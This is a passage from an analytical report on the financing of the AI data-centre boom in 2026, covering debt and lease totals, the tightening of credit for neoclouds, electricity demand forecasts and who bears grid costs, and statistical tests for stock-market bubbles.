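| Infrastructure and asset-backed securities | $60bn | Rent or equipment |
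| Neoclouds' loans secured on GPUs and other assets | $35bn | Customer contracts and chips |

The total is a little over $1 trillion, and the hyperscalers owe about half of it directly. The private credit figure is the least certain because many of these loans are never made public.

Leases add a lot more. Moody's put the hyperscalers' combined lease commitments at $970 billion in February 2026, of which $660 billion was not on their balance sheets. S&P counted $675 billion of leases that hyperscalers had signed but that had not yet begun. These are probably mostly the same leases, so adding the two figures would count many of them twice. A company normally records a lease when it starts to use the building, so much of the $660 billion will reach the balance sheets as data centres open. Guarantees and renewals like Hyperion's may stay off the balance sheets for much longer.

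The Bank of England expects hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). That is more than twice the 2025 figure and about 8 percent of all bonds from investment-grade companies. Goldman Sachs estimates $250 billion for fiscal 2026 but expects $420 billion in 2027. Forecasters had expected much less bond borrowing. In August 2025, Morgan Stanley expected ordinary corporate debt to supply only about $200 billion for data centres over the four years to 2028, and private credit to supply $800 billion.

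The Bank also estimates that hyperscalers' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments exceed $4 trillion. This total is a poor measure of what lenders could lose, because purchase commitments are not loans. If the Bank counted Alphabet's $924 billion of purchase commitments, they would make up almost a quarter of the total.

### Credit tightened in autumn 2026

Bond buyers had become choosy about AI by September. KSL's *Corporate bond buyers get picky with flood of AI debt* describes cautious demand for AI companies' bonds but lively bidding for those of banks and industrial companies, so investors were not short of money in general. Parekh reports that worldwide AI debt issuance fell from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September. A few very large deals can change a monthly total substantially, and SoftBank's bonds alone would be almost half of September's.

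Reuters' *Banks, investors grow wary of AI debt, spooked by market selloff* (2026) cites banking sources who said that some lenders became reluctant in November to finance new deals, even with backing from companies such as Google and Anthropic. A few weeks earlier, banks had been eager to finance such deals. Part of the reason is that lenders already hold so much of this debt. At JPMorgan, the category of property loans that includes data centres had grown from 8 to 12 percent of commercial property lending in three years.

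By early December, investors were demanding higher yields from nearly every AI borrower, but the increases varied greatly. The News International's *Huge divide comes undone as AI debt selloff starts* (2026) and CFi.CN's *AI债务抛售加剧 基础设施融资风险显著分化* (2026) report a Reuters analysis of 110 bonds. The analysis measured the spread, the extra yield over a safe benchmark such as government debt.

| Borrower | Median rise in spread over three months (percentage points) |
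|---|---|
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | 0.15 |
| Chipmakers | 0.30 |
| Data-centre projects | 1.18 |
| Oracle | 1.78 |
| CoreWeave and other neoclouds | 5.57 |

On $10 billion of new debt, the rise would cost one of the first four companies $15 million a year and a neocloud $557 million. Oracle owes far more relative to the cash it generates than the other four hyperscalers do.

Investors quickly lost confidence in CoreWeave's bonds. EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that bonds CoreWeave had issued in June at 9.675 percent were yielding about 15 percent by mid-October. At that yield they were worth roughly 80 cents on the dollar. EconoTimes' *CoreWeave’s High-Yield Bond Yield Reaches 15% as Borrowing Costs Rise* (2026) gives an average yield of 8.41 percent for companies below investment grade. By December,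 CFi.CN gave a yield of about 17.5 percent for neoclouds such as CoreWeave.

CoreWeave's chief executive called the market moves irrational. Customers had not disappeared, and in August he had said that prices for the company's newest chips were setting records. Higher yields don't raise the interest CoreWeave pays on its existing bonds, but they make new borrowing more expensive, and the company has to borrow again to build what it has already sold. If it raised $10 billion at 15 percent instead of June's rate, it would pay over $500 million more a year, about a fifth of its current interest bill.

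CoreWeave has other ways to borrow, analysts told Burns (2026) in *CoreWeave Debt Tumbles Anew as Korean Neocloud IPO Tanks*. The company has said it will avoid expensive unsecured debt and use cheaper loans secured on Nvidia chips. Another neocloud, Nebius, dropped plans for a bond in October and took a $3.5 billion secured loan from Citigroup. Secured loans keep construction going, but each one gives the new lender first claim on more of the chips, so holders of the older unsecured bonds would recover less in a bankruptcy.

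Pimco, one of the world's largest bond investors, bought about $18 billion of the Hyperion bonds in 2025 and put $10 billion into debt for an Oracle data centre in Michigan in April 2026. By late October it had cut both holdings by about half, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in 杨's *报道：AI融资弄潮儿Pimco见好就收，砍半Meta和甲骨文债券仓位，躲过大跌*. The Hyperion bonds had risen as high as 110 cents on the dollar, and Pimco sold while prices were good. The Oracle bonds have since fallen from 98.7 cents to about 88.

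These sales are weaker evidence of danger than they may seem. Pimco had bought at a discount and could take a large profit, and few investors would want to keep $18 billion in one building project. Pimco was still among the largest holders of both bonds, and it had recently bought $4 billion of debt in a SpaceX deal that will help pay for AI. But it turned down several big AI deals this year, including SoftBank's bonds and the Broadcom-backed debt for Anthropic. It seems to have become more selective about borrowers and prices while continuing to invest in AI.

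### The case for these deals

Defenders of these deals argue that the deals put the risk with investors who can bear it. Van Nieuwerburgh sets out this view in his slides, though he has doubts. Pension funds and bond funds mostly invest money they haven't borrowed. If a pension fund puts 1 percent of its assets into data-centre bonds and loses half of that, it is 0.5 percent poorer. A bank with $5 of its own money for every $100 of loans would lose a tenth of that money on the same investment. Chicago Booth adds that many of these lenders do not rely on short-term funding, so a sudden withdrawal of money is less likely to force them to sell.

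Long bonds also protect the borrower. In the first section's example, a sound campus failed because a $7 billion loan came due when nobody would refinance it. Beignet doesn't face that danger because it repays its debt gradually until 2049. PREA Quarterly's *Where Are They Now?* (2026) says deals like Hyperion have pushed back the date when much of the industry's debt falls due, but warns that chip lifespans and debt terms still don't match.

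Developers also argue that little of the building is speculative, because they build only after a tenant has signed. Jon Gray, the president of Blackstone, which profits from these deals, said bubbles usually involve building first and waiting for demand, whereas AI companies worry about keeping up with it. The argument is fair for a campus leased to Meta. It is weaker for one leased to a neocloud or a lab, because the lease protects the developer only if the tenant can keep paying rent, and the tenant may itself be speculating on future customers.

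The defence is strongest for Hyperion, where the lenders have long-term money and a guarantor with large advertising profits. It is much weaker for CoreWeave's unsecured bonds. Banks are also more involved than the defence implies, since the BIS notes that they provide credit lines to the vehicles. Investors can bear a risk comfortably only if they know they have it, and a pension fund that owns Meta's shares, Beignet's bonds and a stake in a private credit fund may not realise that the three investments share a risk.

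### Terms that stay private

Investors can find that out only if they see the contracts, and many are private. Beignet sold its bonds to large institutions under a rule that doesn't require it to file annual accounts with the US securities regulator. The buyers received an offering document and S&P studied the deal, but others depend on what the buyers and S&P choose to share. Borrowers usually disclose even less about private loans. Chicago Booth considers chipmakers' loans and guarantees too opaque to measure reliably.

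The most important hidden terms are often those that let a customer leave. A ten-year contract is worth little to a lender if the customer can cancel after 90 days. Cleary Gottlieb's *Financing the Data Center Boom* (2026) warns that construction delays can give a tenant the right to end its lease, and that a hyperscaler's guarantee may then never take effect. Meta took on the risk of delay at Hyperion, but Parekh reports that Anthropic can cancel a $45 billion deal with the neocloud Nscale if a large project in West Virginia is late. Both would count as long-term contracts with a well-known AI company, but a lender to Nscale could lose the customer if a late power line delayed the project.

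Outsiders also rarely know the guaranteed minimum for each year, the limits on a chipmaker's promise or who holds the junior debt. Reuters found in November that lenders were rechecking deadlines, service obligations and customers' rights to cancel. Cleary Gottlieb thinks newer contracts have less aggressive cancellation rights and looser confidentiality clauses because developers with access to electricity can now bargain harder. These changes help with new deals, but many older contracts will run into the 2030s.

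## Electricity demand forecasts and who pays if they are wrong

A data centre earns nothing until it has electricity. Utilities must start building lines and power stations years before data centres open, so they have to forecast how much electricity the data centres will need. If the forecast is too high, someone has to pay for unused lines and power stations, and if it is too low, finished chips sit idle for lack of power.

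### How utilities forecast data-centre demand

Forecasters can predict demand from homes and shops by extending past trends and adjusting for population, weather and the economy. This works badly for data centres, because a single campus can use as much electricity as a city and may not have existed two years earlier. Utilities instead start with the developers who have asked for a connection, and estimate how many will build, how soon, and how much power they will use.

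PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid and wholesale electricity markets across 13 states and Washington, DC, combines the two methods. PJM (2026) told its members in February that it removes data centres from its records of past demand, forecasts everything else from the trend and then adds data centres back. If it left them in, it would count their growth twice.

PJM relies on the connection requests that utilities submit each year and keeps no list of its own (PJM, 2026). For the next few years, it counts only projects with a firm commitment, such as a service contract. POWER Magazine reports that PJM scales down later projects without a commitment by their chance of completion. A 300-megawatt campus with a contract for 2028 would therefore add 300 megawatts to the forecast, while a campus of the same size planned for 2033, with no contract and a 40 percent chance of completion, would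 add 120. Nobody has a long record from which to estimate these chances.

Connection requests overstate demand because developers ask several utilities to supply the same project. Suppose a developer wants one 500-megawatt campus and applies to four utilities, planning to build wherever power is available first. Each utility receives a serious request from a real company, so together they plan for 2,000 megawatts. The Altoona Mirror's *PA power load growth forecast drops slightly* (2026) calls the extra requests "ghost projects". A former senior director at Google, quoted by RTO Insider, thought there could be five to ten times as many requests as data centres built. That is one person's estimate, but even a much smaller ratio would make the raw total useless as a forecast.

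PJM now makes utilities ask their customers about duplicate requests. It has also hired the consultancy Charles River Associates, whose forecast Stover and Patria (2026) presented to PJM's members. The consultancy estimates the region's total demand for data centres, allows for limits on supply, and compares the result with a separate forecast that adds up individual projects. The estimate of total demand avoids counting ghost projects, but it depends on a guess about how quickly people will adopt AI.

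### US and world forecasts

Official forecasts usually measure electricity in terawatt-hours (TWh). A 200-megawatt campus running day and night uses about 1.75 TWh a year.

| Forecaster | Area | Recent use | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Energy Agency, April 2025 | World | 415 TWh in 2024 | 945 TWh in 2030; 700–1,700 TWh in 2035 |
| Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, December 2024 | United States | 176 TWh in 2023 | 325–580 TWh in 2028 |

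The gap between Berkeley's low and high forecasts equals the electricity used by about 145 data-centre campuses, which would cost $1.2 trillion at $8.2 billion each. Both forecasts were made before companies announced their spending plans for 2026.

Official forecasts have been both too high and too low. In 2007 the US Environmental Protection Agency warned that American data centres might use more than 100 TWh by 2011, nearly double their use in 2006. Use grew much more slowly, partly because operators learned to run more work on each server. In 2016 Berkeley forecast that data centres would use 73 TWh in 2020, but it later estimated that they had passed that level by 2018.

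PJM's latest short-range forecast of data-centre demand was slightly low. PJM (2026) compared its January 2025 forecast for that July with what utilities recorded. The forecast totalled 7.7 gigawatts at the peak, and recorded demand totalled 8.2. In the four areas with recorded figures, demand was 8 percent above the forecast. Boyd (2026) notes in *Data Center Accuracy Report* that the forecasts may include some other large users, which would make the forecast's true shortfall a little bigger.

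This is good evidence that data centres with a grid connection use it, but a six-month forecast mostly covers buildings that already exist. The larger forecasts are for later years. PJM's *Planning* projects that data-centre demand will grow by up to about 30 gigawatts between 2025 and 2030, which would take it to more than four times its July 2025 level.

PA Environment Daily (2026) reports that in January 2026 PJM cut its forecast for the summer of 2028 by 4.4 gigawatts, or 2.6 percent, partly because it vetted large projects more strictly. But PJM raised its forecast of long-term growth from 3.1 to 3.6 percent a year, which would take the summer peak to about 222 gigawatts by 2036. R Street Institute's *A Tale of Two Electricity Forecasts* explains that a project with no commitment moves beyond the next three years instead of dropping out of the forecast. Stricter vetting has therefore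 made the near-term forecast more believable, but most of the uncertainty remains in the forecast for the 2030s.

### What happened when AEP Ohio asked for money

AEP Ohio, the state's largest utility, received so many requests from data centres that it stopped accepting new ones for a time. According to E&E News' *Has Ohio found a way to predict the power needs*, 50 customers wanted 30 gigawatts. AEP Ohio's existing customers have a combined peak of 8 to 10.5 gigawatts. New terms for data centres took effect in July 2025, and the amount of power requested fell in stages.

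| What the developer had to do | Demand remaining |
|---|---|
| Express interest | More than 30 GW |
| Request a study within 45 days and pay for it | 13.0 GW at 36 sites |
| Sign a contract with large financial commitments | 5.6 GW |

The later figures come from New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts ‘right-sized load’ as data center pipeline shrinks further*. The law firm Vorys put the study fee at $10,000 to $100,000. For up to 12 years, the contract requires customers to pay for at least 85 percent of the electricity they reserve, whether or not they use it, according to Energy Central's *Regulator Approves AEP Ohio’s Landmark Data Center Tariff*.

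A $100,000 fee is about a thousandth of one percent of the cost of an $8.2 billion campus, so it would not have stopped anyone who was ready to build. Some developers may have left at that stage because they already knew they would refuse the 12-year commitment. The second drop, from 13.0 to 5.6 gigawatts, is harder to interpret because a developer with a real project might reject the terms and build in another state, or put its own gas turbines beside the data centre. A national forecaster still has to count that demand, even though AEP Ohio can ignore it.

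The association for Ohio's manufacturers, who share the cost of the grid, argues that AEP Ohio had inflated its figures from the beginning, according to Marietta Times' *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working* (2026). Utilities do have a motive to forecast high, because regulators let them earn a return on the lines they build. But AEP Ohio proposed the terms that shrank its own forecast, which is hard to reconcile with a simple plan to inflate it.

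Lower forecasts elsewhere have already changed what PJM plans to buy. PJM had planned an emergency purchase of 6,800 megawatts from new power stations to supply data centres. After utilities lowered their forecasts, analysts at the bank Jefferies said it might need as little as 630 megawatts (Howland, 2026, *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*).

### Who pays for an unused power line

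Suppose a utility spends $1 billion on a power plant and lines for two developers, each of which reserves half the capacity. Repaying $1 billion over 30 years at 7 percent takes $81 million a year. One developer opens its campus and pays its half. The other cancels, which leaves $500 million of the cost, or $40 million a year, for somebody else to pay. The table shows how the $500 million divides under different contracts, in today's money. It assumes the connection accounts for $50 million of each developer's half.

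| What the cancelling developer agreed to pay for | Developer pays | Other customers pay |
|---|---|---|
| Only the electricity it uses | $0 | $500m |
| The connection | $50m | $450m |
| 85% of its share for 12 years | $270m | $230m |
| 85% of its share for 30 years | $425m | $75m |

If the utility has a million other customers, the first contract costs each of them about $40 a year for 30 years. Under the 12-year contract, they pay only $6 million a year in total until it ends, then the full $40 million a year unless the utility finds another user. The contract ends before the costs do, as with CoreWeave's five-year loan and three-year customer contracts, but here households carry the risk instead of lenders.

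Even a 30-year promise to pay is worth little if it comes from a shell company with no money. Utilities can ask for a deposit or for a guarantee from a rich parent company, and a regulator can make the utility's shareholders bear part of the loss.

Real contracts vary in the same way. American Electric Power (AEP), the parent company of AEP Ohio, told PJM that it uses two types. One covers only the connection, while the other, called take-or-pay, requires customers to buy a minimum amount of energy for several years. AEP (2025) reported in September that 77 percent of its projects through 2030 had take-or-pay contracts and 23 percent had connection agreements. If a project with only a connection agreement cancelled, other customers could pay for most of any power plant the utility had built for it.

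Some data-centre developers want stronger protection for other electricity customers, perhaps because rising bills turn neighbours against data centres. According to Utility Dive (2026), Microsoft complained to the federal energy regulator that service agreements in Wisconsin failed to protect other customers.

### Bills that rise before anyone builds

Households can pay for a data centre that never opens, even if no utility builds a line to it. PJM holds auctions in which power stations offer to be available in a future year, and it uses its demand forecast to decide how much to buy. Suppose it needs 100 gigawatts and the auction price is $40 per kilowatt, for a total of $4 billion. If it then adds 5 gigawatts for expected data centres and the extra demand pushes the price up to $80, the total rises to $8.4 billion, because every power station receives the higher price. The data centres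 pay $0.4 billion and everyone else pays $8 billion, twice as much as before. If the data centres never open, the other customers pay nearly all of the $8.4 billion.

*Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (Howland, 2026) reports that PJM's independent market monitor attributes nearly half of the $63.6 billion in charges from the last four auctions to data centres. AEP Ohio's minimum payments do little about this cost, because the company owns power lines but buys electricity from other companies' power stations.

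In November 2026 the monitor and state consumer advocates asked PJM to delay its December auction until it had removed data centres from its demand forecast. They argued that going ahead could cost customers billions of dollars unnecessarily (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*). Their proposal would lower bills, but lower prices also give companies less reason to build power stations. The proposal would work best if data centres had to bring their own supply or accept cuts when electricity ran short.

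### Two earlier mistakes

In 1999 Peter Huber and Mark Mills wrote in *Forbes* that the internet already used 8 percent of American electricity, and that the digital economy could use half within a decade. Jonathan Koomey and colleagues at the Berkeley laboratory checked the calculation and found the 8 percent about eight times too high, largely because Huber and Mills had assumed equipment drew far more power than it did. In 2010 data centres used about 2 percent of American electricity. Today's forecasters have better measurements, including PJM's record of what data centres draw, so they are unlikely to be this wrong about current use, but they can still misjudge how many more data centres will open.

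Between 2000 and 2005, American companies added about 200 gigawatts of gas-fired power stations, equal to roughly a quarter of the country's 1999 generating capacity. They expected fast growth in demand and cheap gas. Instead the economy slowed, gas prices rose, and so many new plants opened that many stood idle for much of the year. Two power producers, Mirant and Calpine, went bankrupt in 2003 and 2005 respectively.

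Most of the owners sold electricity at market prices and had no captive customers to bill for their losses, so shareholders and lenders lost the most. The public gained spare power stations. The plants outlasted their owners' financial troubles, as those of the 1920s electricity companies had, and many generated much more electricity once shale gas made fuel cheap. A similar surplus today would cost households more wherever a regulated utility owned the plants.

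### When power comes too late

Too little power is a more immediate danger than too much. Van Nieuwerburgh wrote in March 2026 that the United States had about 50 gigawatts of data centres and another 36 under construction, and that getting grid capacity and permits could take several years. Late in 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company had chips it couldn't plug in because it lacked finished buildings with power.

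A delay in getting power is expensive because chips lose value while they wait. Suppose rents fall by 20 percent a year and power reaches the $8.2 billion campus a year late. If the owner still retires the chips on the original date, it loses almost a third of the present value of what they would have earned. An owner that had borrowed $7 billion at 8 percent would also owe $560 million in interest for that year, with no income to pay it. Companies can reduce the loss by ordering chips later or sending them to another site, but a neocloud with one large campus has few other places to send them.

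Data centres could also open faster than power stations. *PJM faces 2030 reliability crisis if data center load growth continues* (DiGangi, 2026) describes a study for the Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission whose worst case has supply shortfalls on more than 13 days a year. Grid operators normally plan for one such day in ten years. The worst case is a useful warning of what happens if demand grows and supply doesn't, but regulators would almost certainly act before shortfalls became that frequent, for instance by refusing new connections.

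Data centres could ease this problem by cutting their electricity use for short periods. Switching off for 100 hours a year would reduce the campus's operating hours by about 1 percent and its revenue by roughly $20 million. If that got it connected a year earlier, the owner would gain far more than it lost. The grid would also need fewer new power stations, because demand is close to its peak for only a small part of the year.

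### Local votes and federal rules

Local opposition can also delay a campus. In November 2026 American voters sided against data centres in local ballot measures. Opponents commonly object to higher utility bills, water use and air pollution. Such measures tend to reach the ballot where opposition is already strong, so the results don't measure national opinion. But the votes add a risk that a developer can't remove by signing a contract with a utility.

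State regulators set the terms on which utilities sell electricity to data centres, while the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees wholesale markets and long-distance transmission. In June 2026 FERC ordered regional grid operators to justify or change their rules for large users. FERC (2026) suggested that these rules cover new commercial or industrial sites with peak demand of at least 50 megawatts. It issued separate orders instead of a single national rule, partly because separate orders carry less risk of lawsuits, according to Willkie's *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads* (2026). FERC stopped short of what the Trump administration had wanted, according to *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (Sorg and Paullin, 2026).

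PJM wanted large users that had not brought matching new generation to be the first to lose power. Howland (2026) reports in *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* that FERC, the federal energy regulator, rejected most of the plan on 9 October because it intruded on the states' powers and might be discriminatory.

*Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration* (Patel, 2026) describes new proposals that five grid operators filed in November. PJM (2026) proposes to study new power stations and large users together and finish in one year instead of two. Developers would have to show earlier that they had money and were ready to build. States would see which transmission costs came from data centres and could bill the data centres accordingly. Data centres willing to limit their electricity use could get service while PJM's utilities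 upgraded the grid. PJM asked FERC to decide within 120 days, so developers may not know the final terms until March 2027.

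## What market prices and statistical tests show

A share price is a forecast, because anyone who pays it is betting on what the company will earn. Analysts can work out how large those earnings would have to be to justify the price. They can also study the pattern of prices without considering earnings, or look at what happened after similar rises in the past.

### The growth that a price implies

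Suppose a company will earn $10 billion next year, pays all its earnings to shareholders and has a market value of $320 billion, or 32 times next year's earnings. An undated article, The Daily Upside's *Overenthusiastic or Appropriately Enthusiastic*, gives the same ratio for the Nasdaq 100, an index made up largely of technology companies, compared with 60 in 2000. Suppose also that earnings grow at a rate g for ten years and at 4 percent a year after that. If investors require a yearly return of r, the company is worth

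V = E₁(1 − q¹⁰)/(r − g) + 1.04·E₁(1+g)⁹/[(r − 0.04)(1+r)¹⁰]

where E₁ is next year's earnings and q is (1+g)/(1+r). The first part is the value of ten years of earnings and the second is the value of everything later. With r at 8 percent, V comes to $320 billion when g is about 7.4 percent. At 60 times earnings, g would have to be about 16 percent.

BIS made a similar calculation for the 30 largest companies in each of three share indexes, covering the United States, Europe and Japan, using data from 26 March 2026. It compared the implied growth with each company's median earnings growth since 2003. For the largest companies, implied growth was well above recent historical rates. It was often higher than even the rapid growth that some technology firms had achieved in their short lives, a pace that is harder to sustain as a firm's market share grows.

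These results depend heavily on the return that investors require. If they require 7 percent instead of 8, the $320 billion price implies growth of only 3.5 percent a year for ten years. BIS finds that the return on the largest American shares, relative to how much their prices swing, has been lower since the pandemic than before it, and takes this as a sign of complacency. But if investors are knowingly accepting lower returns, high prices don't show that they expect too much from AI.

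### The Phillips-Shi-Yu test

The most widely used statistical test looks for prices that rise faster and faster, as they should in a bubble. Suppose a share has a fair value of $100 that grows 4 percent a year, and buyers pay an extra $10 only because they expect to sell at a profit. If the extra has a 20 percent chance of vanishing each year, it must grow 35 percent in every year it survives for buyers to earn an average of 8 percent a year on it. While the extra survives, the share price rises 6.8 percent in the first year and 12.3 percent in the sixth.

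Peter Phillips, Shuping Shi and Jun Yu published the test in 2015. It fits an equation to a series of prices:

pₜ − pₜ₋₁ = a + b·pₜ₋₁ + error

Here p is the logarithm of the price, and the full version adds a few recent price changes. If b is zero, the price follows a random walk, which means that it drifts at a steady average rate with unpredictable steps. If b is above zero, growth feeds on itself. With b at 0.05 and no random shocks, a share that rises 1 percent this month will be rising 3.2 percent a month in two years' time. The test then works as follows:

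1. Estimate b over one stretch of the data and divide it by its standard error, which measures how uncertain the estimate is.
2. Do the same for every possible start and end date, down to a minimum length. One long stretch could hide a bubble, because a boom followed by a crash can look like ordinary ups and downs.
3. Take the largest result and compare it with the largest results from thousands of simulated random walks. If it beats 95 percent of them, reject "no bubble" at the 5 percent level.
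4. To date the bubble, take each month in turn and find the largest result among the stretches that end there. The bubble starts when this number rises above its simulated threshold and ends when it falls back below.

### What the tests found in AI shares

Much of this research covers the "Magnificent Seven": Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla. In *Speculative bubbles in the recent AI boom*, Basele, Phillips and Shi (2025) found bubbles in most of these stocks and in the Nasdaq index. Their follow-up, *From Innovation to Speculation* (2026), again found exuberance in most of the seven, concentrated in a few companies such as Nvidia.

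*Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies the same test to monthly Nasdaq prices from 1975 to 2025, and then applies a version that allows for technological progress. *Is There an AI Bubble?* (Sarkar and Wells, 2026) applies a related test to daily prices for 12 companies. This test allows for changes in volatility, because a volatile price can look like an explosive one.

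| Study | Test | Nasdaq index in the AI boom | Companies with a bubble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basele and colleagues | Standard, December 2022 to January 2025 | Bubble | Six of seven (not Apple) |
| Chen and colleagues | Standard, to December 2025 | No bubble | Microsoft, Alphabet, Tesla, Nvidia |
| Chen and colleagues | Adjusted for technology | No bubble | Tesla, Apple |
| Sarkar and Wells | Adjusted for volatility, 2022 to 2026 | No bubble | Alphabet, Nvidia, TSMC, Broadcom, Palantir, Micron |

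The studies disagree about the Nasdaq even though two of them used the same basic test, so the choice of data and thresholds matters. A negative result for the whole index is also weak evidence that there is no bubble. In data for 1975 to 2005, the standard test barely detects the dotcom bubble, with a result of 2.199 against a threshold of 2.175. Apart from a brief signal in May 1996, it dates the start of the bubble to November 1999, four months before the peak. Sarkar and Wells' version dates the start to April 1995.

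Statistical tests can also detect bubbles that don't exist. Chen and colleagues simulated a market with no bubble, in which a new technology makes dividends grow faster for some years before the effect fades. The simulated investors price shares correctly, but prices still accelerate while the technology spreads. The standard test should have raised a false alarm 5 percent of the time, but it did so in 93 percent of simulations using share prices and in all of those using the ratio of prices to dividends.

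In their adjusted version, Chen and colleagues estimate how the Nasdaq moved with patents, productivity and investment in information technology from 2006 to 2019, then use this relationship to predict prices for 2020 to 2025. Actual prices averaged about 17 percent below the prediction, and the gap showed no sign of explosive growth. This doesn't reassure me much, because they estimate that a 10 percent increase in IT investment is associated with share prices about 23 percent higher. Technology companies that built far too many data centres would therefore raise the estimated fair value of their own shares. The result held when Chen and colleagues left out IT investment, but a boom can also affect patents and productivity. They accept this, and say that their finding limits how much speculation there could have been but doesn't rule it out.

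Sarkar and Wells' results are more worrying for chipmakers. Their test finds bubbles in six of the 12 companies they studied, compared with 11 for a test from 2011. In three of the six, Alphabet, TSMC and Micron, a bubble began in September or October 2025 and was still going when the data ended. Their threshold gives a company with no bubble about a 10 percent chance of a false alarm, so testing 12 such companies would produce about one false alarm on average.

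In these tests, a bubble can end without a crash. Sarkar and Wells date the end of Nvidia's bubble to September 2024, but two months later its shares were at $147, eight times their January 2023 price. Investors who sold when the test first detected a bubble, in November 2023, would have missed a large gain.

### What happened after earlier run-ups

The economist Eugene Fama defines a bubble as an irrational rise in price that implies a predictable fall, and he doubts that anyone can identify one in advance. *Bubbles for Fama* (Greenwood, Shleifer and You, 2017) tested his view on American shares. It found 40 cases between 1928 and 2012 in which an industry's shares had at least doubled within two years and had beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points. In 21 of these cases the industry crashed, meaning that its shares fell by at least 40 percent at some point in the next two years.

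| Rise in two years, both in total and relative to the market | US industries that crashed | Foreign industry groups that crashed |
|---|---|---|
| Any size of rise or fall | 14% | 24% |
| 50% or more | 20% | 36% |
| 100% or more | 53% | 50% |
| 150% or more | 80% | 67% |

Fama was still right about average returns. Over the two years after a run-up, the 21 industries that crashed lost an average of 42 percent and the other 19 gained 46 percent, so an investor who bought all 40 would have roughly broken even.

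Greenwood and colleagues could predict whether shares would crash much better than when. In the 21 cases that crashed, prices peaked about half a year after the shares first met the test, rising another 30 percent on average in the meantime. Nine of the crashes began within three months, but German technology shares met the test in March 1998 and did not peak until 23 months later. An investor who bet against them in March 1998 might have run out of money before the crash.

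Run-ups that ended in a crash tended, more than others, to have rising volatility, accelerating prices, heavy sales of new shares and especially large gains among young companies. In the American cases, growth in the industry's revenue did not help distinguish the run-ups that crashed from those that did not, so fast-growing AI revenue does not rule out a crash.

Chip shares looked a lot like these cases in mid-2026. State Street's *Mind on the Market* (2026) reports that by 10 July, the main index of chip shares was ahead of the Magnificent Seven by nearly 80 percentage points for the year. It was roughly 70 points ahead of the S&P 500. AI companies have also sold a lot of new shares, including in Anthropic's record offering. I would still not put the chance of a crash at exactly 53 percent, because the 40 cases include four industries from the late 1920s and four from the late 1990s, so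 they contain far fewer than 40 separate booms.

### The falls of 2026

US-traded chipmakers lost about $1.3 trillion of market value on 5 June, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Chip slump erases $1.3 trillion in stock market value* (2026). Tech Times' *AI Chip Stock Selloff Erased $1 Trillion* (2026) attributes the fall to a Broadcom forecast for AI sales that fell short of analysts' targets and to strong employment figures that revived fears of higher interest rates. Chip shares dropped around the world again on 23 June (ABC News' *Tech stocks are plummeting. Is AI to blame?* (2026)).

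A larger fall came in the autumn. In mid-October, Mullick (2026), in *US chip stocks face $2 trillion loss*, again blamed expectations of higher interest rates, along with the cost of AI infrastructure. By the middle of November, companies supplying the AI boom had lost $4.2 trillion since June, according to Schmedders. That is nearly as much as Nvidia's entire value in March. AI shares then rallied at the end of the month. (The daily and monthly losses cover different groups of companies, so they can't be added up to reach the total.)

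Higher interest rates can lower a company's value even if its expected earnings don't change, because investors require a higher return. If the required return on the $320 billion company rises from 8 to 8.5 percent, its value falls by about 12 percent. Broadcom's forecast, in contrast, was news about demand for AI. Since the interest-rate news and the forecast arrived in the same week in June, the size of the fall doesn't show how much confidence investors had lost in AI.

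### Default insurance and fund managers

Market prices also reflect lenders' views of default risk. A credit default swap is insurance against a borrower's default. The buyer pays a yearly premium, called the spread, and the seller covers the loss if the borrower fails to pay. If a default would cost lenders 60 percent of their money, a spread of 0.6 percent a year implies roughly a 1 percent chance of default each year, ignoring any extra that sellers charge for bearing the risk.

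In January 2026, *Financing the AI boom* noted that share prices had run far ahead of debt-market prices. By mid-year, BIS found that average spreads had begun to widen somewhat for 14 AI companies with investment-grade ratings, including Nvidia, Oracle and the four biggest spenders. Share prices still implied large gains. Even a 0.2-percentage-point rise in spreads would add only about a third of a percentage point to the yearly chance of default, so insurers were not expecting these companies to fail.

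Share prices and the cost of default insurance can rise together even if shareholders and lenders hold the same beliefs. Suppose a company owes $100 billion and is certain to be worth $300 billion, so its shares are worth $200 billion. It then makes a huge bet on AI, after which it will be worth either $540 billion or $60 billion, with equal chances. The average is still $300 billion, but the shares are now worth $220 billion and the debt only $80 billion, because shareholders keep everything above $100 billion if the bet succeeds, while lenders share the loss if it fails. A risky investment boom should therefore raise both share prices and the cost of default insurance, whether or not shares are overpriced. In autumn, however, both markets weakened, with shares falling and AI borrowers' bond spreads rising.

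Many professional investors have said they see a bubble. In Bank of America's survey of fund managers in November 2025, 45 percent named an AI bubble as the biggest tail risk, meaning an unlikely event that would do great damage. For the first time in about 20 years, more of them thought companies were investing too much than too little. Opinions may have changed since the falls of 2026. Fund managers who see a bubble may still keep their AI shares, because clients could leave if the fund missed another 30 percent rise.

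### A bubble or a mistaken model

Fama's deeper objection is that any test for mispricing also tests the model used to estimate fair value. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) applies this to AI. It defines "residual exuberance" as the gap between the logarithm of a share's price and the logarithm of its estimated fair value. A large gap may mean that the price is too high or that the estimate is too low.

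Suppose two analysts agree that the $320 billion company's earnings will grow 4 percent a year forever. One thinks investors should require a return of 8 percent, values the company at $250 billion and calls the remaining $70 billion of its price a bubble. The other thinks 7 percent is enough, values it at $333 billion and sees no bubble. If the price then drops to $250 billion, the first analyst says the bubble has burst, while the second says investors now require 8 percent. Both explanations fit every price, and neither analyst can observe the required return directly.

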